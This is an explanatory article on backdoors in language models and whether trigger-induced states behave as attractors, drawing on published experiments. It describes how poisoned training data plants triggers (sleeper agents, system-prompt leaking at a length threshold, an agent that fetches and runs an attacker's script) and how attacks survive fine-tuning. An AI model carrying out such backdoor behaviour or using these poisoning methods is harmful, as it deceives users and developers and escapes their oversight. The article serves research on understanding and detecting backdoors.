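# Backdoor Triggers in Language Models as Attractor States

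## What is a backdoor trigger, and how is one planted in a language model?

A backdoor in a language model is a behaviour that someone plants during training and that appears only when the input meets a chosen condition. That condition, called the trigger, can be a nonsense word, a phrase, a date, a writing style, or even the length of the prompt. The target behaviour is what the model does when the trigger is present, and it can range from producing one fixed sentence to following a whole policy, such as answering requests it would otherwise refuse. On clean inputs, which don't contain the trigger, a backdoored model behaves much like an ordinary one, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor.

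An attacker can plant a backdoor by slipping text onto web pages that a developer will later scrape, or by publishing tampered model weights for others to download. The backdoor gives the attacker some control over a model that other people run. Researchers also plant backdoors, to get a model whose hidden behaviour they know in advance. One example is the sleeper agent, a language model trained to behave well until a trigger appears and then to pursue a harmful policy.

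Researchers understand fairly well how to plant a backdoor, but less well what the trigger then does inside the model. One hypothesis is that the trigger moves the model's internal state into a region that draws in nearby states, as an attractor does in a dynamical system, though most backdoor papers refer to regions, directions and circuits rather than attractors.

Two rates measure how well a backdoor works. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the target behaviour appears. The false trigger rate is the share of clean inputs on which it appears. Neither is very informative alone, since a model that showed the target behaviour on every input would score 100% on both.

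### The training objective

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It computes a probability for every possible next token based on the tokens so far, and it writes by picking one and repeating. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce a loss, a number that is large when the model gave a low probability to the text that came next in the training data.

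An attacker who poisons data leaves this procedure alone and changes only the examples. Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026), in *MetaBackdoor*, write out the standard recipe. Take a clean dataset of pairs (x, y), where x is an input and y the right answer. Choose some of the inputs, work the trigger t into each, and replace the answer with the target y\*. Mix these poisoned pairs back in with the clean ones. The developer, who may know nothing of this, then looks for the weights that minimise

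total loss = Σ over clean pairs of ℓ( f(x), y ) + Σ over poisoned pairs of ℓ( f(x + t), y\* )

where f is the model, ℓ is the loss on one example and x + t is the input with the trigger in it.

Minimizing the second sum alone would not plant a backdoor, because a model could bring it to zero by producing y\* for every input. In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) kept clean examples in their poisoned data for this reason. When training includes both sums, similar inputs have different answers depending on whether t is present, so the model can make both sums small only by letting its output depend on t. The model therefore learns a conditional rule that nobody wrote into the code.

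Suppose a bookshop fine-tunes a model (trains an existing model further) on 10,000 question-and-answer pairs, of which 9,800 are clean and 200 are poisoned. In the poisoned pairs, the customer's question contains the phrase "copper lantern" and the answer is always "The shop has closed." Suppose also that the model can learn every clean answer perfectly. If it ignores the phrase, the best it can do is give the closing sentence a 2% probability everywhere. The loss is then ln 50, about 3.9, on each poisoned pair and about 0.02 on each clean one, or roughly 980 in total. If it uses the phrase, the total can fall almost to zero. With a hundred times as much clean data, the total loss from ignoring the phrase rises to about 1,900, because the model gives the closing sentence a lower probability and so incurs a larger loss on each poisoned pair. Real training is messier than this, but the example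 helps explain why a small amount of poison can still be effective in a large amount of clean text.

After training, the attacker tests the model on 500 new questions containing "copper lantern", and 480 get the closing sentence, an attack success rate of 96%. When the attacker removes the phrase from the same questions, one gets the closing sentence, a false trigger rate of 0.2%. The attacker then tries 500 questions that contain "lantern" but not "copper", which customers might ask when looking for a novel with "lantern" in its title. These inputs are also clean because they lack the full trigger, but 210 of them get the closing sentence, a false trigger rate of 42%.

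Real backdoors have this flaw. The two sums don't specify which part of the trigger should count, so the model can learn any rule that fits the examples. In *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021) planted a backdoor in BERT, an early transformer model, to make it rate any film review as positive if the review contained a fourteen-word sentence about seeing the film with friends at a nearby cinema. The full sentence worked on 96% of negative reviews, but the fragment "I have watched this movie last weekend" worked on 93%, and two other fragments worked on 94% and 40%. An unpoisoned model got 6% to 7% of the same reviews wrong. Yang and colleagues introduced the false trigger rate to detect this flaw. They measured it on inputs containing part of the trigger, which is a far harder test than a random sample of clean text.

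The remedy is to add clean training examples that contain part of the trigger and keep their correct answer, because how precisely a trigger works depends on which clean examples accompany the poisoned ones. *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) adds these near misses to the training objective as a third sum. Its trigger needs one word in the instruction and another in the text to be processed. Each word could also appear alone or in the wrong place, so the paper uses seven kinds of near miss. With 3% of the training data poisoned, the attack on LLaMA-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, reached a 100% success rate on an emotion-labelling task, with a false trigger rate below 2.06%.

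### BadNets

Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026), in *You Are the Trigger*, credit the first hidden Trojan in a neural network to a 2013 work by Geigel, but the research on language models mostly grew out of a study of image recognition. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, considered a customer who pays someone else to train a network, or downloads a trained one, and checks it only by its accuracy on ordinary images. An attacker could in principle add a second network that detects the trigger and overrides the first, but the customer fixes the architecture, so the attacker has to get the same effect from the weights alone.

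They began with handwritten digits. The trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in the original images. They copied some of the training images, added the pixel, changed the labels and retrained the network. One set of attacks aimed to make the network misread one digit as another whenever the trigger was present, and they tried all 90 combinations. The error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the network failed to give the attacker's label on at most 0.09% of triggered images. Even in 2017, the target behaviour could be a rule instead of one fixed output. In a harder attack, the network was trained to label every triggered digit as the next digit up. This worked on more than 99% of triggered images, and the average error on clean images was 0.48%, against 0.50% for a network trained without the backdoor.

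The second experiment used photographs of American traffic signs. The trigger was a sticker about the size of a Post-it note, showing a yellow square, a bomb or a flower, and the backdoor was meant to make the network label stop signs as speed-limit signs. The three backdoored networks did so for 90.3%, 94.2% and 93.7% of triggered stop signs. Their average accuracy on clean signs was between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for the network without a backdoor, but the accuracy of the network with the bomb trigger on real speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. Gu and colleagues also stuck a yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

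A neural network computes in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by weights and passes the result through a simple non-linear function. Its outputs are called activations. Gu and colleagues then examined the activations inside the traffic-sign network. In one of its last image-processing layers, they found three groups of neurons that were active only when the sticker was in the picture. The trigger did not affect the rest of that layer.

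The backdoor partly survived when a user retrained the network for another task, because the user left the earlier layers, including those trigger-detecting neurons, unchanged. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored network trained on American signs and retrained its final layers from scratch on clean Swedish signs, which fall into five classes instead of three. The new network scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs, slightly better than a baseline derived from an American network with no backdoor (72.7%). With the sticker present, it scored 61.6%, compared with 70.2% for the baseline. The sticker now caused extra mistakes but no longer produced a label of the attacker's choosing. When the attacker multiplied the weights leading into those neurons by 20 before handing the network over, accuracy on Swedish signs with the sticker fell to 45.1%, about 25 points below the baseline, and accuracy on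 clean signs fell to 68.3%.

### From images to text

The attack needed little change to work on text. In *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems*, Dai and Chen (2019) trained a recurrent network, an older design that processes text word by word, to sort film reviews into positive and negative. They inserted an innocuous sentence about watching a 3D movie at random points in some negative reviews and relabelled those reviews as positive. With 100 such reviews and a training set of 10,000, a fifteen-word trigger sentence flipped about 95% of negative test reviews, and a five-word one flipped 82%. With 200, both sentences flipped more than 96%. Accuracy on clean reviews stayed within about a percentage point of the 84.5% scored by a model trained without the altered reviews.

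By 2020 most people no longer trained text models from scratch. They downloaded a pretrained model and fine-tuned it on their own data, which might overwrite whatever an attacker had put there. Kurita and colleagues worked out when it would. Call the attacker's loss L_P and the user's loss L_FT. One small step of the user's training, with step size η, changes the attacker's loss by approximately

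−η ∇L_P · ∇L_FT

where ∇ marks the gradient, the direction in which a loss rises fastest. If the two gradients point in opposing directions, the product is negative, the attacker's loss goes up and the backdoor weakens. So they added a penalty during poisoning that discourages such opposition. Their triggers were rare letter strings such as "cf", which a user's data will hardly ever contain and so will hardly ever retrain. In the case where it mattered most, poisoning on one set of film reviews and fine-tuning on another, plain poisoning flipped 14.5% of negative sentences and the penalised version 99.8%. With product or restaurant reviews as the attacker's data, plain poisoning already reached 100%.

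Kurita and colleagues also changed the trigger's embedding, the vector a model turns a token into as its first step. They replaced the embedding of "cf" with the average embedding of ten words strongly associated with the target class, such as "great" and "amazing". The trigger therefore started out near words that already pushed the model toward that class.

In a later attack, described in *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020) made "James Bond" a trigger for positive sentiment using training examples that never mention James Bond, so searching the data for the phrase would not find them. They also ran the attack on language models and translation systems. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) planted the same trigger while training a model to follow instructions across many tasks. The trigger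 also affected tasks that had no poisoned examples. When tested on detecting toxic or obscene comments, the model labeled abusive messages harmless if they contained the name.

### How much poison it takes

Earlier work on poisoning pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from general text, assumed that an attacker controls some percentage of the data. Even 0.1% of a large model's data is a huge number of documents, so the threat seemed to shrink as models grew. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested that assumption by training models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on between 6 billion and 260 billion tokens. They placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random in the data and trained three models for each set-up, 72 in all.

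Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets), then several hundred random tokens. The attack was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger. Its success was measured by how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output. Perplexity is high when text is improbable to a language model, and a rise of 50 marked a visible breakdown. Models of every size showed a rise above 200 at the end of training with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.0035% for the smallest model on its standard amount of data. The effect was about the same even though the smallest model's share was about twenty times larger.

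Because gibberish is easy to teach, Souly and colleagues also planted a backdoor that switches the model from English to German. They did this in Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, by resuming its training from a saved midpoint. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, even as the poisoning rate varied from 0.1% to 5%. They found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, on harmful questions with refusals and an equal number of harmful questions with a trigger and compliant answers, all mixed with harmless material. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 training examples barely changed how many poisoned ones the attack needed. For a German-switching backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo, success passed 80% between 50 and 90 poisoned examples at all three dataset sizes they tried. In their fitted curves for fine-tuning, the required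 number grows as the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset size, which is almost no growth, though they warn that many other formulas would fit.

They acknowledge that the cause is unclear. Packing many poisoned examples into the same training step made each one less effective, so they suspect that the number of separate updates on poisoned data matters. The result covers only models of up to 13 billion parameters and quite simple behaviours.

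It also left open whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives in the finished model. In their own small test, fine-tuning Pythia to answer German questions in English almost eliminated the language-switch backdoor. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found that a backdoor could survive a full training pipeline. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then used only clean data to turn each into an agent that issues commands on a computer. The trigger was a file path containing a company's name, and the target behaviour was a command that downloads and runs an attacker's script. From smallest to largest, the finished agents issued the command on 13.1%, 51.9% and 92.7% of triggered prompts, although all three had the same amount of poison. A prompt counted as a success if any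 of 32 attempts produced the command, so the chance on a single attempt is well below these figures. On ordinary command-line requests the rate was 0.0%. The backdoor still sometimes worked in the 4-billion-parameter model at a poisoning rate of 0.0005%, or about half a million tokens, close to the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents.

### Kinds of trigger

*Rethinking Reasoning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of backdoors that target a model's reasoning, separates explicit triggers, which are particular characters or sentences, from implicit ones, which are properties of the text such as its style. A rare token such as Kurita and colleagues' "cf" seldom activates a backdoor by accident, but it looks odd to anyone who inspects the input. An ordinary phrase such as "James Bond" passes inspection but may also appear in text that wasn't meant to activate the backdoor.

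A style trigger is a way of writing rather than a fixed set of words. Fanchao Qi and colleagues (2021, reviewed by Souly and colleagues) made such triggers by rewriting whole inputs in a different style or a chosen grammatical pattern. Date triggers depend even less on surface wording. Sara Price and colleagues (2024) used mentions of events that took place after the model's training, so a headline written after the attacker planted the backdoor could still activate it. To respond, the model has to infer something about the text as a whole.

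Wen and colleagues use the length of the input as the trigger, regardless of its content. Their backdoor can fire when the token count reaches a threshold, falls within a band or equals one exact number. This is possible because a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, receives information about each token's position as well as its identity. As few as 90 poisoned examples were enough to plant the backdoor. In one version, the model reveals its system prompt, the developer's hidden instructions, once the input is long enough. In another, an ordinary conversation grows until it crosses the threshold, with no attacker present. Wen and colleagues intervened separately on padding and formatting and found that the trigger depended instead on the pattern of relative positions between tokens.

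In speech models, the trigger can be a person's voice. Krčo and colleagues fine-tuned speech models to output a fixed sentence for ordinary recordings of the actor Judi Dench and a normal transcript for other voices. They first trained the models to tell speakers apart, then to associate Dench's voice with the target sentence. On new recordings of her, the attack succeeded 90.2% of the time with Whisper-medium, OpenAI's transcription model, and 97.0% with Nvidia's Parakeet. The false trigger rates on other celebrities' voices were 1.7% and 0%, respectively. For two Qwen models that take audio directly into a language model, the false trigger rate was 3.8% on other celebrities' voices, but about 26% and 19% on a different benchmark of clean speech. As with the fragments of a trigger sentence, a false trigger rate is hard to interpret without knowing which clean inputs were tested.

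### Looking inside a language model

All of these triggers, from a two-letter token to a property spread over thousands of tokens, act through the same mechanism. A transformer has a stack of layers, often several dozen, and each layer computes an activation for every token, which is a vector of typically thousands of numbers. Each token position has a running vector, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output, and the model computes its next-token probabilities from the final state of that vector. Attention, one of the two main parts of a layer, carries information from earlier positions to later ones, so a trigger near the start of a prompt can affect words written much later.

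A backdoored model's triggered state is the set of activations it has when the trigger is present. Researchers commonly use four tools to study it.

A linear probe is a classifier trained to recognise some property, such as whether the prompt contained the trigger, from a model's activations. It takes a weighted sum of the activations and compares it with a threshold. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information in an accessible form, but the model may not use it.

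Activation patching tests whether a model uses a particular activation to produce the target behaviour. The researcher runs the model on a triggered prompt, saves the activation at one layer and position, and copies it into a second run on a clean prompt. If the target behaviour now appears, that one activation was enough to cause it. Copying the clean activation into the triggered run shows whether the behaviour depends on the activation it replaces.

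In steering, a researcher adds a vector to the model's activations as it runs and observes how its behaviour changes. For a backdoor, the natural vector to use is the backdoor direction, which is the average difference between triggered and clean activations at a layer. Adding this direction during a clean run may produce the target behaviour, and subtracting it during a triggered run may suppress that behaviour.

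A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to something a person can name, such as German text or a refusal. A feature that is active on triggered prompts and almost nowhere else would be a candidate for the model's internal signal that the trigger is present, much like the sticker-detecting neurons that Gu and colleagues found in 2017. To check that those neurons affected the network's output, they multiplied the weights into them, and accuracy on triggered signs fell.

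## What does it mean to call a triggered state an attractor?

A dynamical system is anything that changes over time according to rules, such as a pendulum, an insect population or a network of neurons. Its state is the list of numbers that describes it at one moment. Its update map F turns the state at one step into the state at the next, so x_{t+1} = F(x_t). A state x\* for which F(x\*) = x\* is a fixed point, and a system that starts exactly there stays there.

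Some fixed points attract nearby states and others don't. A ball at the bottom of a bowl rolls back after a nudge, while a ball balanced on top of a hill rolls away. *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain* (Khona and Fiete, 2021) defines an attractor as the smallest set of states to which all nearby states eventually flow. A stable fixed point is the simplest case. An attractor can also be a cycle the system repeats forever, a continuous curve of resting states, or a chaotic set, in which the state keeps moving unpredictably without ever leaving. An attractor's basin is the set of starting states that lead to it. If a system has several attractors, a boundary separates their basins, and two almost identical states on opposite sides of it end up at different attractors.

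*Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (Hopfield, 1982) showed how attractors could work as a memory. Each neuron in Hopfield's network repeatedly adds up weighted signals from the others, switching on if the total passes a threshold and off if it doesn't. He chose the weights so that certain patterns became stable, then started the network from damaged copies of those patterns. With 30 neurons and five stored patterns, the network reached the nearest pattern more than 90% of the time when five or fewer neurons were wrong, and about 20% of the time when twelve were wrong. These numbers give a rough measure of the size of a basin. When he started the network from random states, about 10% of runs ended in stable states that matched none of the stored patterns, so a network can have attractors that nobody intended to store.

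Hopfield also compared his network with a linear one. If a linear network has learned to answer input S₁ with output O₁ and input S₂ with output O₂, it answers the mixture 0.6 S₁ + 0.4 S₂ with 0.6 O₁ + 0.4 O₂. Hopfield's network would most likely produce O₁ alone. If triggered states are attractors, a weak or partial trigger should similarly leave a backdoored model close to either its clean state or its triggered state.

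### A worked example

The state of the map x → tanh(2x) is a single number. The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The map has three fixed points, at 0 and near −0.957 and 0.957. Close to 0, each step roughly doubles x, so the state moves away. Close to either outer point, each step shrinks the remaining distance to about a sixth. Every negative starting value therefore ends near −0.957 and every positive one near 0.957, with 0 as the boundary.

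The lower attractor represents a model's clean state, and the upper one represents its triggered state. The system is at −0.9 when a trigger pushes it up by 1.2, to 0.3. It then moves to 0.54, 0.79, 0.92 and 0.95, and settles near 0.957. If the push is only 0.8, the system lands at −0.1 and moves to −0.20, −0.38, −0.64 and −0.85 on its way to −0.957. A push of 1.5 ends in the same place as a push of 1.2, because the final state depends only on which side of the boundary the system lands on.

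If we replace the map with x → x, every state is a fixed point, but none is an attractor because nearby states don't move toward it. The push of 1.2 leaves the system at 0.3, and the push of 0.8 leaves it at −0.1. Later steps preserve this additive shift without returning the system to its old state or moving it the rest of the way to a new one.

In a transformer, a vector that an early layer writes into the residual stream remains there until a later layer cancels it. A triggered state could last through all the layers for this reason alone, even if nearby states don't converge on it. Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, makes a related point about steering. Steering adds the same vector to every state, so it moves neighbouring states by the same amount and can draw them together only indirectly, by changing how later layers respond.

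An attractor and a shift may look the same in the model's output. Suppose the target behaviour appears whenever the final x is above 0. Both systems then produce it after a push of 1.2 but not after a push of 0.8, so the outputs alone would show a sharp threshold in each. Picking the most probable next token is an all-or-nothing choice of this kind. Researchers can distinguish an attractor from a shift only by looking at the activations and checking whether states that start at 0.3 and 0.6 end up in the same place.

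### Layers and tokens

Two processes in a language model could serve as time. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) treats them as separate clocks, and *Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026) calls their paths vertical and horizontal.

The vertical path runs through the layers during one forward pass, the computation that yields a single next-token prediction. It follows the rule

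x_{ℓ+1} = x_ℓ + f_ℓ(x_ℓ)

where x_ℓ is the residual stream as it enters layer ℓ and f_ℓ(x_ℓ) is what that layer adds. The horizontal path runs through the generated text. The model adds each new token to the context, which is all the text so far, and runs the whole stack of layers again:

s_{n+1} = (s_n, y_{n+1})

where s_n is the context and y_{n+1} is the token the model picks next.

The definition of an attractor doesn't strictly apply to the layers. It concerns where states go eventually, and a forward pass has only between 6 and about 100 layers, by Farid's count. In the tanh example, a state that starts at 0.3 has only reached 0.79 after two steps. The layers also have different weights, so the update map changes at every step, and a fixed point of one layer may not be a fixed point of the next. If a state has settled at 0.957 in the tanh example and then passes through two layers that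 apply x → tanh(x/2), whose only attractor is 0, it falls to 0.45 and then to 0.22.

One response is to weaken the definition. Nishikawa, Suzuki and Tagawa (2026), in *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers*, use "basin" for a set of states that lead to the same output through the remaining layers, but note that this is not a basin in the strict sense. The definition is easy to apply but too weak to test the attractor hypothesis. Even the identity map x → x, which leaves every state unchanged, has basins by this standard if the output is the sign of x.

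A more informative test is to take two runs that differ at an early layer and measure whether they differ less at a later one. Activations tend to grow through the layers, as *Transformer Dynamics* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2025) found in Llama 3.1 8B, so the distance between two states can increase even while their directions become more similar. Comparing angles, or distances relative to the length of the vectors, avoids this problem.

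Generation fits the definition better, because the model's output becomes part of its next input, the weights stay the same, and the process can continue for thousands of steps. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025), models paraphrased a text, then paraphrased the result, and so on. The texts soon settled into short cycles, which persisted when the experimenters changed the prompt or altered the text.

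Jones proved that attractors exist in a related system. He fed a small Qwen model the average embedding of all possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities, in place of each chosen token. He always put this vector at the same position after the same prompt, so the update map never changed. The system has an attracting cycle of eight steps. At another setting it has two attracting cycles, of two and three steps, so the starting state can determine which cycle the model ends up in.

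Jones notes that ordinary generation is a different system because the context keeps growing. The full state therefore never repeats, and Farid concludes that an attractor can describe only part of the state, such as the most recent tokens. Sampling also adds randomness, which can push the model out of an attractor. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, Farid found that the chance of escaping a repetitive loop rises with the sampling temperature, much as heat helps a particle escape from a well. The model may also never settle. Jaca and colleagues slightly perturbed the prompt embeddings and found that the resulting runs could suddenly diverge, though their activations stayed within bounds. This behavior is compatible with a chaotic attractor. A backdoor that plants a whole policy might only need the model to stay within a region while its wording varies.

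A more practical difficulty is that the trigger usually stays in the context. Neuroscientists can switch off a stimulus and see whether the brain activity it caused continues. A transformer's attention can draw on the trigger again for every new token, so a model that misbehaves for 500 tokens may be responding to the trigger at each one. A recurrent network, by contrast, has to carry the effect of past inputs in its internal state. *Design of intentional backdoors in sequential models* (2019) examined a backdoored recurrent agent as it navigated an environment. Some of its internal values reacted to the trigger and soon returned to normal, while others stayed outside their normal range for a long time. Only the backdoored agent showed this lasting change, which the experimenters analysed by altering those values by hand.

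### Attractors in the backdoor literature

Most backdoor papers don't use the word "attractor", but papers on related problems sometimes use similar terms without describing a dynamical process. *Manifold of Failure* (2026) maps prompts by how far a model's answers depart from safe behaviour, and defines an "attraction basin" as any connected area of the map above a cut-off. For Llama-3-8B, 370 of the 394 filled cells qualified. This shows that the model's failures cover a wide range of prompts, but the map doesn't track how states change over time, so it is not evidence that activations inside the model converge.

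Chia and Pan (2025) come closer to the hypothesis in *Probing Latent Subspaces in LLM for AI Security*. They studied jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules) rather than planted backdoors. Drawing on neuroscience, they proposed that safe and jailbroken states are semi-stable attractors, and that a large enough push in the right direction moves a model from one to the other. They tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by adding a vector based on the average difference between the two states. Of 99 prompts on which this had already worked twice, nine showed a statistically significant effect in further runs.

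The push was still visible in later layers, which Chia and Pan took as a sign of attractor dynamics, but an additive shift would also remain visible. They didn't test how large the push had to be, or whether the model corrected smaller pushes. Their results therefore fit a simple direction and an attractor equally well.

### Five tests

Neuroscientists look for several signs of an attractor. According to Khona and Fiete, the system's states should cluster in a small part of the space available to them, return there after a disturbance, and remain there once the input that selected them has gone. Adapted to backdoors, and with the addition of a threshold and a causal check, this gives five tests:

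1. Convergence: many different triggered prompts lead to one region of activation space, and their activations draw together on the way.
2. Threshold: as the trigger gets stronger, the model stays near its clean state up to some point and then goes over to the triggered state, with few stable states in between.
3. Recovery: after a small push away from the triggered state, later layers or tokens bring the model back.
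4. Persistence: the triggered state outlasts the trigger.
5. Sufficiency: putting a model's activations into the region produces the target behaviour without the trigger.

Convergence is the easiest sign of an attractor to find and to misread. Triggered prompts all share the trigger, so some clustering is inevitable. A fair comparison would use prompts that share a harmless phrase. Khona and Fiete also warn that a purely feedforward network, in which signals never loop back, can compress its inputs into a few dimensions and so produce both clustering and rapid recovery. They therefore treat persistence as the essential sign of an attractor in the brain. Their warning about feedforward networks applies directly to a forward pass through a transformer, which contains no loop.

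In an early example of clustering, *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms Of Backdoored Language Models* (2023) trained toy models on pairs of positive, negative and neutral words. After the first layer, the activations formed one cluster for each sentiment, and the trigger occupied a separate region even though it was also a positive word. Pairs with mixed sentiments fell between the clusters, like the blends Hopfield expected from a linear network. Later layers might still have separated these mixtures.

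Success rates can't be used to tell whether there is a threshold inside the model. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, one fragment of the cinema sentence worked on 40% of negative reviews. The fragment might have moved every review part of the way toward the triggered state, with 40% ending up just past the point where the label changes. Or it might have moved 40% of them all the way to the triggered state while the others fell back. The success rate would be the same in both cases, but the activations would be quite different.

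Whether a state recovers from a push depends partly on the push's direction. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) found in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* that ordinary models damp small pushes up to an angle that varies with direction. A triggered state that withstands random pushes might still give way to a small push toward the clean state, so researchers need to test both kinds of push.

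To test persistence, a researcher can delete the trigger from the context once the target behaviour has begun. But the model's own output remains, and almost any model given half an answer in French will continue in French. The researcher should therefore give an unpoisoned model the same text as a control. If that model continues in the same way, the text is enough to explain the behaviour.

Activation patching or steering can test sufficiency, but a positive result would support a simple direction as much as an attractor. Varying how long and how hard the model is steered is more informative. If there is an attractor, one push across the boundary should work about as well as continuous steering, and pushing harder should add little. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) reported a similar effect in ordinary models.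 They steered a single token into a refusal region, and later tokens stayed there.

### Rival descriptions

The simplest alternative to an attractor is that the trigger adds a vector along some direction, and the target behaviour appears when enough of that vector is present. Half the vector would then cause half the displacement. Later layers would pass the displacement on without correcting it, so a disturbed triggered state would stay disturbed. Subtracting the backdoor direction should suppress the behaviour in proportion to the amount removed, until the output changes.

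*Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces* (2026) cites earlier findings that a linear map relates the activations at neighbouring layers almost perfectly, and *LLM Forensics* (2026) suggests that a few sparse feature directions may carry rare triggers. An exactly linear map, even with a constant added, can't have two separate attractors. If it leaves two points fixed, it also leaves every point on the line between them fixed, so neither can attract its neighbours on that line. But an almost linear map can have two attractors, because a slight nonlinearity in the few dimensions that matter may be enough. A good linear fit across all activations therefore doesn't rule out two attractors.

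A backdoor could also be a gated circuit, in which some components detect the trigger, others carry the signal and others turn it into output. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) describes such a circuit in a model that switches from English to French after a three-word Latin phrase. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) found that the attention heads involved in language-switching triggers partly overlap with those that handle language choice in ordinary text.

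A gate can have a threshold too, so finding a threshold wouldn't favour an attractor over a circuit. Recovery from damage is a better way to tell them apart. In a simple chain of components, damage to the signal halfway along should remain, while an attractor would rebuild the full triggered state from a partial one. Kulumba and colleagues found that corrupting a single token position at any layer stopped the backdoor. That fits a circuit, but corrupting a whole position is a large disturbance that could also push a state out of its basin. It also harmed the model's general abilities. Removing only part of the signal and checking whether it recovers would be a better test. Both descriptions could also be right, if a circuit detects the trigger and pushes the model across the boundary of an attractor's basin.

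Finally, the trigger might switch the model's persona, the character it writes as. A model trained on text by many people can imitate many of them, and the poisoned examples might teach it to change from a careful assistant to a reckless one. In that case, several traits should change together, including some that the poisoned examples never showed. A prompt that describes the reckless character should lead to much the same state, and so should other backdoors that switch the model to a similar character.

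The attractor hypothesis is compatible with a change of any breadth, from a single sentence to a whole personality. A persona, however, need not resist small pushes. It could lie along a linear direction and weaken gradually as someone subtracts that direction. It could also last through a long answer simply because the text so far is in character. A backdoor that only made a model print one fixed sentence would therefore be evidence against a persona switch, but it would not settle whether the triggered state is an attractor.

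## Do language models have attracting regions at all?

Experiments on language models without backdoors suggest that some layers bring nearby activations closer together, and that some disturbed activations move back toward their usual path. These effects are local and cover only part of a forward pass, and none of the experiments found a strict fixed point. The results can make it more plausible that a planted trigger creates an attractor, since there would be little reason to expect this if activations in ordinary models never drew together. They can't confirm it, because none of the experiments tested a backdoor.

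### Activation plateaus

A researcher can run two prompts that differ only in their last word and record the activation at that word after an early layer. The researcher then feeds the model blends of the two activations, starting with 90% of the first and 10% of the second, then 80% and 20%, and so on. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus and sensitive directions*, found that small changes to an early activation in GPT-2 had almost no effect on later ones, and they called this flat stretch an activation plateau. If later layers simply passed the difference on, the final activation would instead change steadily with the blend.

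In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) ran the blending experiment on two families of open models, OLMo and Qwen2, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. One pair of prompts began "The house at the end of the street was" and ended in either "very" or "in". In the smallest model, the final activation stayed close to that of the first prompt, jumped, and then stayed close to that of the second. When the prompts ended in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the change was almost a straight line, which Janiak and colleagues took to mean that both belong to one region. Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated passages, the jump was sharper in larger models and after more training. Untrained models gave nearly straight lines, so the plateaus come from training and not from the architecture alone. Google's Gemma models were an exception in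 these tests, although Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim later found plateaus in Gemma-2-9B.

A sharp jump at the end of the network could still come from one late threshold. Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus*, checked this by recording every layer of GPT-2 Large. For each blend, they divided the distance to one original activation by the sum of the distances to both. Initially evenly spaced blends moved toward one original or the other, and each further layer flattened the plateaus and sharpened the boundary. The states in the tanh example behave the same way, whereas an additive shift would have kept the blends evenly spaced.

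Shinkle and Heimersheim also traced the plateaus to each layer's feedforward block, or MLP, which processes each token position separately. The plateaus disappeared when they held the output of these blocks constant across all the blends, while holding the attention output constant made little difference. However, some pairs of prompts showed no plateau at all, and a blend is an artificial state that ordinary text may never produce. A trigger changes the text, so the model computes a complete activation for the triggered prompt and may never pass through the states in between.

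### Error correction across layers

One explanation for plateaus is that models correct errors. A model seems to represent more features than its activations have dimensions, so the features overlap slightly and interfere. In theory, a model that computes with overlapping features has to suppress this interference without suppressing the features. It should then be more sensitive to a push along a feature's direction than to an equally large push along a mixture of directions.

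Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested this by rotating activations at the second layer and measuring the change near the end of the network. They took their candidate directions from matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". For each pair of directions, they measured how far they had to push before the model left its plateau, and fitted the results to

|a|^p + |b|^p = 1

where a and b are the pushes along the two directions, each divided by the push that direction needs on its own. If p is 2, a mixture works as well as a pure direction. If p is larger, the mixture needs a bigger push. The median was 2.30 for directions based on concepts and 2.02 for random ones, and the result for concepts held up in six models. At 2.3, an even mixture needs a push only about 5% larger than a pure direction does, so the preference is consistent but slight.

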